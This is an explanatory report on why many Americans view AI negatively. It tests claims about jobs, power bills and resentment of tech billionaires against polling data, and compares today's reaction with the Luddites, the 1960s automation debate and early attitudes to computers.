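# Public Opinion on AI and Economic Grievance: Living Costs, Wealth and Fear of Job Loss

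## What does it mean to say that economic grievance makes AI unpopular?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States is more negative than positive, and it has become more negative while use of AI has spread. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. It found that 49% used AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and write text on request, up from 33% in 2024. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Users do not seem to find chatbots useless, since 30% of all adults said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it.

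A common explanation for AI's unpopularity is that many people already felt economic grievance, the sense of being worse off than one should be because other people or the rules are unfair, and came to direct it at AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in a year when American consumer prices rose faster than they had in four decades. *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), from the news site Axios, gives the usual version of this explanation, which is that people worry AI will "steal their jobs, jack up electricity rates and further enrich the wealthy", and also lists harm to the environment as a concern.

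The statement that economic grievance makes AI unpopular combines three claims. The work claim is that people dislike AI because they fear for their jobs. The bills claim is that they blame AI for what they pay, above all for electricity. The owners claim is that they resent the very rich people who own AI companies and expect those people to collect the gains. Writers often run these claims together. Rapley (2025), for instance, wrote on UnHerd that opposition was growing both because AI helps push up electricity prices and because its benefits seem to go only to oligarchs. But one claim can be true of a person when another is not. A retired couple may live beside a data center, a building full of computers that uses a great deal of electricity to train or run AI and other software. They have a power bill but no jobs to lose. A junior lawyer may fear for her job and also own shares in Google.

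### AI populism and the dispute about it

The writer Jasmine Sun made the best-known version of the owners claim in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), published in her newsletter jasmi.news. She defined AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists think that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it onto an unwilling public for ends such as layoffs and surveillance. Their objection doesn't depend on whether AI is useful, so they may oppose it even if they concede that ChatGPT helps them or that self-driving taxis are somewhat safer.

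This would explain how everyone can use AI daily and still tell pollsters that they hate it, a puzzle Sun had raised two months earlier in *my week with the AI populists*. People can do both if they object to the project and not to the tool. But her definition describes a type of critic. She drew it from conversations in Washington and reactions online, and it leaves open how many Americans fit it. She also quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people's view of a technology depends on what it does to their incomes. His idea differs from hers because someone whose income is at risk may have no opinion about billionaires.

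Josh Marshall raised a similar possibility in *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, published in November 2025 by Talking Points Memo, the political news site he founded. He had expected hostility to AI among educated, left-leaning readers like his own, but was surprised to see recent polls show it across ages and parties. Since a handful of enormously rich people make the main decisions about AI, he wondered whether opposition to it had become part of the argument over wealth inequality, perhaps inseparable from it. But he warned that an explanation can make perfect logical sense and still have a highly uncertain relationship to what the public feels.

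Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a book on the Luddites, thinks Sun misunderstands how people think about AI. In *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026), he suggests that most people see it as "an extension of an already inequitable system" that makes the inequality grow faster, and doubts that they picture a plot by billionaires. He regards AI populism as ordinary populism, in which AI has come to stand for expensive housing, disappearing entry-level jobs and the enormous power of a few technology firms.

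An example from *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, illustrates Merchant's point. An AI assistant could leave a doctor more time for each patient, or the practice's managers could use the same software to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. A person who expects the firings is expressing a view of managers. This is a distributional belief, meaning a belief about who gains and who loses from a change. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, described a widespread belief of this kind in *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), an article in The Atlantic. He said that after twenty years of watching technology, many Americans are not convinced that they will be among the winners.

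### A longer list of causes

The economist Paul Krugman drew up a wider list in June 2026. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, offered five causes, which he called "not mutually exclusive":

- The industry frightened people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years.
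- Many people feel that they have no choice. Employers press staff to use AI, and Google put it into its search engine without a way to opt out.
- Data centers are large, visible and hungry for land, water and electricity.
- Technology companies had lost the public's trust before ChatGPT existed.
- People associate AI with the "tech oligarchs" who promote it, at a time when many already worry about wealth and power at the top.

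Only part of this list is economic. The industry's warnings relate to the claim about work, the oligarchs to the claim about owners, and data centers to the claim about bills, though some neighbors may only dislike how data centers look. A well-paid person could resent compulsory AI or distrust Meta as much as a poor person could. Krugman also doesn't estimate how much each cause matters. He matches plausible reasons to poll results, and the same results would fit if two of the five causes accounted for nearly all of AI's unpopularity. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, published in September, Krugman (2026) moved closer to the purely economic account. He argued that the boom in AI investment enriches a few people and helps to raise interest rates while creating hardly any jobs.

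Some of the hostility to AI seems to have little to do with jobs or living costs. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults about AI's effects and let them describe its risks in their own words. Pew reported in *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* that, among those who rated the risks to society as high, the most common reason was the erosion of human skills and connections. According to New Space Economy's account of the Pew figures, 27% of this group gave that reason, 18% mentioned inaccurate information and 17% mentioned losing control of the technology.

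People's answers about AI's risks depend on how pollsters ask. In October 2026, the polling firm Ipsos gave people a list of possible risks and had them rate each one. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it. A list reminds people of worries they might not have mentioned on their own, while an open question draws out what comes to mind first, which may not be what most influences their opinion of AI.

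People may also dislike AI because of the quality of what it produces. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) recounted that University of Central Florida graduates booed the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield on May 8, 2026, when she told them AI was "the next industrial revolution". Merchant attributed the boos to young people having heard for years that AI would erase their careers. An opinion piece in The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, argued that such students are "not just worried about jobs" and have learned from social media to expect slop (cheap, mass-produced content), manipulation and addictive apps. Both explanations fit the boos, and each was probably true of some students.

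### Reading the evidence

Pollsters often summarize opinion as net favorability, the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. The same subtraction for the question about society in Gottfried and colleagues' Pew survey gives 16 minus 40, or −24. Such figures depend partly on the answers offered. Pew let people say "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 44% did. In the Ipsos poll, nearly everyone gave one answer or the other, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% good. Some of the gap between Pew's 40% and Ipsos's 57% is probably due to the form of the question rather than bad news in the eight months between the polls.

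Pew also asked what AI would do to respondents personally, and the balance was only −8. People can worry about themselves and their families (personal concern) without worrying about the country as a whole (societal concern), and vice versa. A tenured professor may feel safe herself but expect AI to ruin her students' prospects, so we can't tell from a finding that people worry about "jobs" whose jobs they have in mind.

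Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. A voter can hate AI and still choose a candidate because of health care. Sun wrote in April 2026 that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue among American voters. The following month, she said on the podcast Bankless that AI populism was not yet a primary force in national politics. Both statements can be true if AI's salience started low.

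To understand the claim about bills, we have to distinguish the price level, which is what things cost, from the inflation rate, which is how fast that cost is rising. Suppose a week's groceries cost $100 and prices rise by 10% a year for two years, taking the bill to $121. In the third year inflation drops to 2%, but the bill still rises to $123.42. Unless the shopper's pay has also grown by about 23% over the three years, she can afford less than when she started. Affordability, meaning whether people feel that their income covers what they need, therefore depends on the price level and can stay poor long after inflation comes down.

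Rapley put the rise in American electricity prices at 40% over five years and nearly 7% in 2025. A 40% rise over five years averages about 7% a year, so 2025 was typical. Households pay the whole increase, including the part that came before AI investment took off in late 2024. People could easily blame AI for increases it did not cause, and they could also fail to notice increases it did cause. The bills claim is about whether people blame AI for high bills, whatever the true causes.

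Unlike an experiment, a correlation does not by itself show that one attitude causes another. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked how large a guaranteed income they would want before they gave up their job. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their work would settle for less. Jacobs warns that his data cannot show the direction of this relationship, so they do not establish that the threat of AI makes people less attached to their jobs. Pessimistic people may both accept less money and expect the worst of AI. Pessimism would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences both attitudes and makes them look causally linked. Party loyalty is the obvious confounder in American opinion on AI.

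A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers divide respondents at random, show one group a text about, say, layoffs at firms that use AI and another group something neutral, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment gives the groups similar shares of pessimists and of Democrats, so a clear difference in the answers must come from the text. But the method only tests whether an argument can shift opinion over a few minutes, and people may have formed their actual opinions some other way.

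### What each claim predicts

If the work claim is right, people who think their own job is in danger should dislike AI more than people of the same age and party who feel secure. Hostility should probably also rise with occupational exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist with, but this is a weaker test because workers in exposed occupations may also get the most use out of AI. In experiments, news of job losses should make people more hostile, and a credible promise of protection should make them less hostile. Finding that retired people are as hostile as workers would count against the claim, unless the worry is about society as a whole, which retired people can fully share. Money alone may not relieve the fear of losing work, since only 26% of the people in Jacobs' survey valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued the work for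 its own sake, so this fear overlaps with the supposedly non-economic fear of losing skills.

The claim that rising bills make AI unpopular requires that people feel squeezed and that they connect the squeeze with AI. If the claim is right, people who struggle to pay should be more hostile to AI than those who do not, and hostility should be stronger where power bills have jumped or data centers have been built. When asked why their bills rose, people should mention data centers without prompting. If they name the government, the power company or grocery chains instead, the claim is doubtful, even if they all dislike AI. People short of money may also dislike most institutions, so their hostility to AI has to exceed that general dislike to be much evidence of a grievance about AI in particular.

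If people dislike AI because of who owns it, distrust of billionaires should go with dislike of AI within each party. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would not show this, because the parties already differ so much on inequality. A better test is an experiment that describes the same AI system to everyone and varies who owns it or who receives the profits. If opinions barely change, ownership is not what bothers people. On Sun's definition, finding AI useful should do little to reduce an AI populist's opposition to it, whereas if Merchant is right, opinions of AI should follow opinions of big business and the economy generally, and facts about particular AI executives should add little.

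All three claims also have to explain the timing. The Asia Times essay *I love AI and why you should too* (2025) pointed out that Americans largely embraced the car, television, the computer and industrial automation, each of which also threatened to leave some of them worse off. The risk of losing out therefore can't explain AI's unpopularity by itself. Either the grievances must be worse now, or AI must look more threatening than those technologies did. The grievances may also interact statistically, so that a person who both fears for her job and resents billionaires is more hostile to AI than the sum of the two effects would suggest. If the non-economic explanations are better, people with safe jobs, manageable bills and no resentment of the rich should dislike AI nearly as much as everyone else does.

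## How unpopular is AI, and with whom?

In the best recent polls, more Americans are negative than positive about AI, by margins of 15 to 43 percentage points. Roser (2026) compared five of these polls in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data. He included only polls with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Many other polls use opt-in panels that anyone can join, and their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll that Roser mentions, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3% agreed.

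Much of the variation between the five polls comes from whether they offer a middle answer. The October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post left almost no room for one and had the highest positive share, 42%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Few people are positive about AI when they can answer "both equally". In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% thought that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% thought that it does more good. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also found that 9% were more excited than concerned. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found 18% positive on a five-point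 scale with a midpoint.

| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | Subject of the question | Positive | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28; 3,488 adults | Whether more AI in daily life makes you more excited or more concerned | 9% | 52% | 37% |
| Gallup | May 4–11; 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more good or more harm | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the U.S. over the next 10 years | 18% | 39% | 43% |
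| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| ABC News | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | 1% |

An NBC News poll from March 2026 falls inside this range, with 26% positive about AI and 46% negative.

People with strong feelings about AI are mostly against it. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. People were more positive about its effect on their own lives, which 50% rated good and 49% bad. At least 7% of adults must therefore think AI is good for them but bad for society.

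Poll results differ less when the question is about speed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. In Pew's February survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. But wanting AI to slow down is different from disliking it. Between 61% and 65% of every age group in the Pew survey thought AI was advancing too quickly, although the groups disagreed about whether it would harm society.

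### How wording moves the result

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests political messages for Democrats, got very different results from two similar questions about AI. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* shows both results on one slide and credits them to a survey of 8,559 people on January 22–25, 2026.

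The share of pessimists is nearly the same in both results, but pessimists outnumber optimists by two to one in the first, while the two groups are about equal in the second. This is because more people took a side on the second question, and almost all of the extra people were optimists. On the first question, 43% took neither side. That includes 29% who said they were not sure and 14% who are missing from the slide, perhaps because they chose a neutral answer. The slide gives only two answers to the second question, and these leave out 15%.

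Responses to Pew's February question about society and the ABC question differ in a similar way. Without a middle answer, the negative share is 17 points higher and the positive share is 26 points higher. People with no firm view of AI seem to lean slightly toward it when pressed, while those with a firm view seem mostly hostile. This is only a guess, because the Blue Rose questions also differ in subject. People may think of better products when asked about "future development" and of layoffs or fake videos when asked about "society as a whole".

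Opinion also seems less negative when the question names a product. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America; 41% said good and 40% said bad. Voters may have been judging a tool they knew rather than an industry.

### When opinion got worse

Pew's question about concern and excitement goes back furthest. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 37% of adults were more concerned than excited in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. By early August 2023 the share was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 question defined AI as programs that learn tasks such as recognizing speech. Pew dropped this definition in 2022 and got almost the same result, so the change in wording probably made little difference.

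So the whole increase came within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Prices were high in those months but rising more slowly than in 2022, so no new economic shock explains the jump. Economic grievance can still explain it if people already felt aggrieved and began to direct that grievance at AI once ChatGPT came out.

Other polls show a recovery and then a second decline:

- The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.
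- Voters in the Napolitan News Service polls were evenly split in June 2023. By July 2025, 48% called AI programs good for America and 28% called them bad, but five months later they were evenly split again.
- In the Quinnipiac University polls, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so many of the new pessimists may have been people who had not made up their minds.

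The second decline seems to have stopped by the spring of 2026. Quinnipiac University's September release, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 53% expecting more harm, about the same as in March. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and June–July, and the share with negative views went from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

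Americans became less hostile to AI between 2023 and 2025 even though they were still paying the higher prices, so high prices alone don't easily explain their opinion of AI. They turned against it again in late 2025, and the cause must be something that changed around then, such as news of layoffs, rising power bills or the behavior of AI itself.

### Age

The share of U.S. adults who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved since 2023, but it combines two large changes that cancel out. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023 it was 19 points higher among people 65 and older than among those under 30, but Pew now describes the two groups as about equally concerned.

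Young people are usually the most negative when pollsters ask what AI will do, rather than how people feel about it. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reported that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Gallup's figure for adults under 30 rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

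Older people are more often unsure, which explains part of this difference. In Pew's survey, 21% of those 65 and older said they did not know how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those under 30. Among those who gave a view, 52% of the younger group and 44% of the older group expected a bad effect, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8.

Adults under 30 are more negative about AI's effect on society than people aged 30 to 64. Unfamiliarity can't explain this, since two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and older. Fear for jobs explains some of it. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, but this only brought them level with people aged 30 to 64, so they must have other objections as well.

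Annenberg asked what impact AI would have in 13 areas of life, and adults under 30 were more negative than those 65 and older in every one. The widest gap was over the environment, where 67% of the younger group and 35% of the older group expected harm. The gap was 28 points for household utility costs and about 20 points for jobs, education, the creative arts and the accuracy of news. Some of this may come from experience. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their own creativity, compared with 2% of people 65 and older. Another 25% of the younger group said chatbots helped their creativity.

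Young people have also become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who trusted them at least somewhat to do so fell from 30% to 20% in one year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

These results describe young people's opinions but don't show what caused them. Young adults lean Democratic, so party may explain some of the difference between age groups. Blue Rose Research found the opposite pattern when it asked about AI's future development, with people aged 18 to 34 the most optimistic (47% to 36%) and people over 65 the least (41% to 44%). The choice of question may explain this. Blue Rose also recruits from online panels, and if anyone can join them, Roser's Holocaust example is a reason to be careful with its results for young people in particular.

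### Party

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. By June 2025 the parties were about even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew's text in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). A year later, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Roser's figures.

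This reversal followed the change of president in January 2025. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. People generally trust the government more when their own party runs it, and President Trump has strongly supported the AI industry. But the parties also diverged in their views of AI companies. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were equally doubtful that companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had doubts.

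The size of the party gap depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, a 16-point gap between the parties. When Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the country, the gap was only 5 points, with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans answering negatively. Independents may be the most hostile group. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April and found unfavorable views among 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats.

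Party loyalty influences opinion of AI, but it can't account for most of the hostility. Even among Republicans, 47% in the ABC poll called AI bad for society.

### Sex, income and education

Women are more negative about AI than men. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reported that 43% of women expected AI to be bad for society and 11% expected it to be good. Among men, 36% expected it to be bad and 22% good. Men were about evenly divided on whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, while women were twice as likely to expect harm as benefit. Women and men are now almost equally likely to use chatbots, but men are more likely to use them daily (27% against 20%) and to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% against 25%).

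Income is where the economic explanation should show up most easily, and the evidence for it there is mixed. Quinnipiac's March poll asked separately how concerned and how excited people were:

| Household income | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 40% | 79% | 29% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 39% | 84% | 35% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 39% | 83% | 36% |
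| Over $200,000 | 31% | 76% | 52% |

People with low incomes are no more concerned about AI than people with middle or fairly high incomes. They are less excited about it, which could be because they expect the benefits to go to someone else or because they have less use for AI at work. Only households with incomes above $200,000 stand out, but that group is small and has a large margin of error.

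People with a four-year college degree were also both more concerned and more excited about AI than people without one. Among graduates, 86% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 77% of non-graduates, and 43% were at least somewhat excited, compared with 31%. A poll that measured only concern would make graduates look like AI's main critics.

Answers to Blue Rose's question about the future development of AI don't fit a simple link between hardship and hostility. Black respondents were more optimistic than pessimistic by 14 points, while white respondents without a degree were slightly pessimistic, even though Black households have lower incomes on average than white households.

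But income is a crude measure of economic grievance. A family that earns $120,000 and pays a large mortgage may feel poorer than a retired couple with $45,000 and no debts. A weak link between income and concern about AI counts against the idea that poor people in particular dislike AI, but we can infer less from it about people who feel squeezed or cheated, since they exist at most income levels.

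### People who use AI

Regular users think better of AI than other people do, but even they are not enthusiastic. In Annenberg's June–July 2026 survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the United States, and 9% expected a positive one. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day that month, 29% expected a negative impact and 29% a positive one.

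People who like AI are more likely to use it, and some who dislike it may have given it up, so the link between use and approval doesn't show that using AI makes people like it more. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between Annenberg's two survey waves. Over the same months, the remaining heavy users became more positive and non-users more negative, as one would expect if some skeptics had stopped using it. These groups are small enough that the changes could also be due to chance.

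Heavy users of AI are more optimistic than non-users about some of its effects, but not others. On education, 44% of heavy users expected a positive impact, compared with 14% of non-users. On jobs, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative impact, and the two groups were just as close on privacy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that regular users are no more supportive of data centers than other people.

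Knowing more about AI seems to increase both concern and excitement. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited, at 12% against 3%.

### Which risks people see

The full list of risks in the October ABC poll makes it possible to compare economic fears with others. These are the shares who saw a "high risk" of each:

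- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- increased economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Two of the five risks are economic, and they rank second and fourth. Most people hold economic and non-economic fears at once, so a poll with questions only about jobs could make AI's unpopularity look economic. The risks people expect also may not be why they dislike AI. A person may be certain that AI will help hackers but dislike it mainly for another reason.

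Poll results on extinction risk from AI depend heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. These results are compatible because a person can think extinction unlikely and still be concerned about it.

Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas and found a similar mixture. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected good than harm. Opinion was most negative about personal privacy and data security, at 69% negative and 6% positive, followed by children's safety online and then jobs. It was much less negative about "the economy", at 38% negative and 19% positive. Annenberg asked about some areas in the spring and others in the summer, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between jobs and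 the economy is wide. Many people apparently think AI could help the economy, or at least not harm it, and still leave fewer people with work.

Few people see large benefits to weigh against these risks. According to ABC News, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive, and 13% that it would create many new jobs.

In the ABC poll, similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. Views differed far more by party, with 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk. That 30-point gap is nearly twice the partisan gap on extinction and more than twice the gap on losing the ability to make decisions. A wealthy Democrat is probably more likely than a poor Republican to worry about AI and inequality, which suggests that the worry depends more on how people think the economy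 works than on their income.

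## Were earlier machines, computers and the internet received as badly?

Krugman argues that Americans used to welcome new technology, so their hostility to AI needs a special explanation. He was responding to Pew's report on its February 2026 survey, which said that new technology often meets "a degree of curiosity as well as skepticism". If Pew is right, people may be reacting to AI much as they do to most new things, and economic grievance would explain less of their reaction. Earlier technologies arrived in good times and in bad, so we can test the role of grievance more directly by checking whether hard times made people more hostile to them.

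A fair comparison needs similar questions asked at similar stages of adoption. People's approval of the car today is poor evidence of how pedestrians felt about it in 1905. National polls go back only to the 1930s, so we have to judge the most famous case of resistance by what people did.

### The machine-breakers of the 1810s

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. In Nottinghamshire they were knitters who made stockings on hand-operated frames, which they usually rented. In Yorkshire they were croppers, skilled men who finished woolen cloth with heavy shears. In Lancashire many were handloom weavers.

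The Luddites were all getting poorer. Their piece rates had been falling for years, and the war with Napoleon had closed many export markets. Then bad harvests pushed the price of bread close to a record in 1812. Wages bought less food just as work became scarce, so the Luddites struggled with living costs and also feared losing work.

The Luddites' demands varied by trade. The Nottinghamshire knitters had no new machine to object to, since the stocking frame was more than two hundred years old. They wanted employers to pay the customary rates, to stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and to stop selling cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. They often spared the frames of employers who complied. The croppers and weavers faced new machines that did their work with less skilled labor. The croppers wanted Parliament to enforce old laws against such machinery, but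 it repealed them in 1809. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of troops to the textile districts.

In *The Technology Trap*, Frey, the economic historian whom Sun quotes, places the Luddites in a long wave of machinery riots across Europe and China. Tech-Human's review of the book describes how middle-income craft jobs disappeared as factories spread, while profits rose and workers' share of national income fell. More than half a century passed before average people gained. "Three generations of working people were made worse off", Frey writes, so the Luddites were right about their own prospects, even though their great-grandchildren lived better.

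The riots show how angry some workers were, but not what most English people thought about machinery. We also can't tell from them whether poverty or the machines mattered more, because workers faced both at once. The best clue comes from the knitters, who attacked old machines and chose their targets by how the owner treated people, so machine-breaking did not require a new technology.

### Enabling and replacing technologies

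Frey's theory that attitudes to technology follow incomes depends on a distinction between enabling and replacing technologies, which he explains in a passage quoted by jasmi.news. An enabling technology lets people do something new or do their work better. The telescope, for example, let astronomers see the moons of Jupiter and put hardly anyone out of a job. A replacing technology does work that people already do, as the power loom did when it threatened the living of handloom weavers. Frey expects people to resist replacing technologies much more than enabling ones.

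He uses this division to explain two centuries of history. According to City Journal's summary of his argument, machines mostly replaced workers early in the Industrial Revolution, mostly enabled them for much of the twentieth century, and began to replace them again toward the end of that century. If attitudes follow incomes, Americans should have welcomed technology in the middle decades of the twentieth century and become warier after that.

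However, workers who oppose a machine also need power to stop it. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* recounts Frey's examples from before industrialization, when craft guilds fought inventions that would make their members obsolete. Rulers who feared unrest usually took the guilds' side. As late as the early nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna. A review published by the London School of Economics takes the distribution of political power to be Frey's main point. The spread of a technology therefore doesn't show that people liked it.

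The theory has two weak points. First, the same machine can belong to both types. A spreadsheet enables the accountant who plans a budget and replaces the clerk who used to add up the columns. Second, people form opinions before they know how a technology will affect their incomes, so their attitudes can only follow their expectations, which may be badly wrong.

### The automation scare around 1960

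People worried about automation well before it was widespread. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted in 1950 that self-correcting machines would cause worse unemployment than the Great Depression. In 1964, 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists sent President Johnson an open letter about the "cybernation revolution". They blamed it for unemployment, inequality and a growing number of people with no place in the economy, and asked for a guaranteed national income.

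Few of these warnings were based on data. John I. Snyder, the president of U.S. Industries, said that automated machines were replacing workers at a rate of 40,000 a week, or about two million a year. The Detroit Free Press reported that he had no figures to back this up. It also quoted the sociologist Daniel Bell, a member of the commission Congress had just set up to study automation, as saying "Nobody knows a damn thing about it".

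According to The American Interest, the debate followed the economy. Writers worried about machines taking jobs when unemployment rose, but in good years they worried about what people would do with so much leisure. The 1964 letter concluded that machines must be displacing people, because unemployment had stayed high after the recession of 1958 while productivity grew by more than 3.5% a year. The national commission rejected this idea in 1966, after finding that 16 of the 36 largest industries were unlikely to see any automation in the next ten years. By then spending on the Vietnam War was pushing unemployment down toward 3.4%, and the debate ended almost at once.

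This history seems to support the view that hard times make people hostile to technology, but it covers what professors, officials and union leaders wrote. Ordinary workers seem to have been much calmer. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* reports that in 1965 the pollster Louis Harris asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. Only 8% did, and more than three in four said it would make no difference to them.

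The Harris poll measured only people's concern about their own jobs. The poll was also taken in 1965, when unemployment was already falling, and Harris might have found more fear in 1958 or 1961. Marist Poll compares Harris's 8% with a 2025 Quinnipiac University poll in which 56% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. That comparison exaggerates the change because Quinnipiac asked about jobs in general, not people's own.

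The owners of the machines attracted little attention around 1960. Computers came from large, staid corporations such as IBM and Sperry-Rand, and The American Interest notes that entrepreneurs and technologists took little part in the debate. Unions were strong enough to bargain over the gains. Walter Reuther, who led the autoworkers' union, pushed for a guaranteed annual wage to give employers less reason to replace people with machines. He and other union leaders saw automation as more good than bad, partly because they expected it to eliminate the dirtiest jobs. Workers who expected a share of the profits had less to resent, which may help explain Harris's low figure.

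Even in prosperous times, though, many Americans were uneasy about rapid change in general. HuffPost's *These 16 Polls Show How American Thinking Has (And Hasn’t) Changed* (2018) found that in 1968, with unemployment very low, 55% of Americans thought scientific research was changing the world too fast. When HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated the question fifty years later, 41% thought so.

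### Computers in the 1970s and 1980s

Americans in the early 1970s generally thought computers improved life, but many worried that they were dehumanizing. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), published in *Computer* magazine, reported a major national survey. In a 1971 survey for Time magazine and AFIPS, a federation of computing societies, 54% agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. Students at Berkeley had already made the punch card, which universities used to register them for courses, a symbol of this complaint. They saw the computer as a tool of the people in charge, much as AI populists see AI, and their objection was not about wages.

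A few years later, Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) put the same statement to its respondents, and only 37% of the adults agreed. Creative Computing was a magazine for hobbyists and probably did not draw a random sample, so the lower figure is weak evidence that opinion improved. The survey also found that young people were more pessimistic than adults about computers and jobs, nearly half a century before ChatGPT. Among adults, 70% thought computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated and 13% disagreed, compared with 61% and 23% among young people.

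Canadians were much more worried about jobs. In a survey by the Government of Canada (1972), 70% said computers would cause unemployment, and only 47% thought they would bring a higher standard of living. Most (73%) also expected more leisure time, though many doubted that they would use it well. Women were less positive than men about the benefits and more afraid of harm, so the gap between the sexes over AI has a precedent.

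The share of Canadians who agreed that computers would cause unemployment is about the same as the share of Americans who expect AI to cut jobs, which Quinnipiac University (2026) put at seven in ten. The Canadian survey probably overstates fear, because respondents had to agree or disagree with statements, and people tend to agree with what an interviewer reads out. Still, a large majority could expect computers to destroy jobs without a movement forming against computers like the present one against AI.

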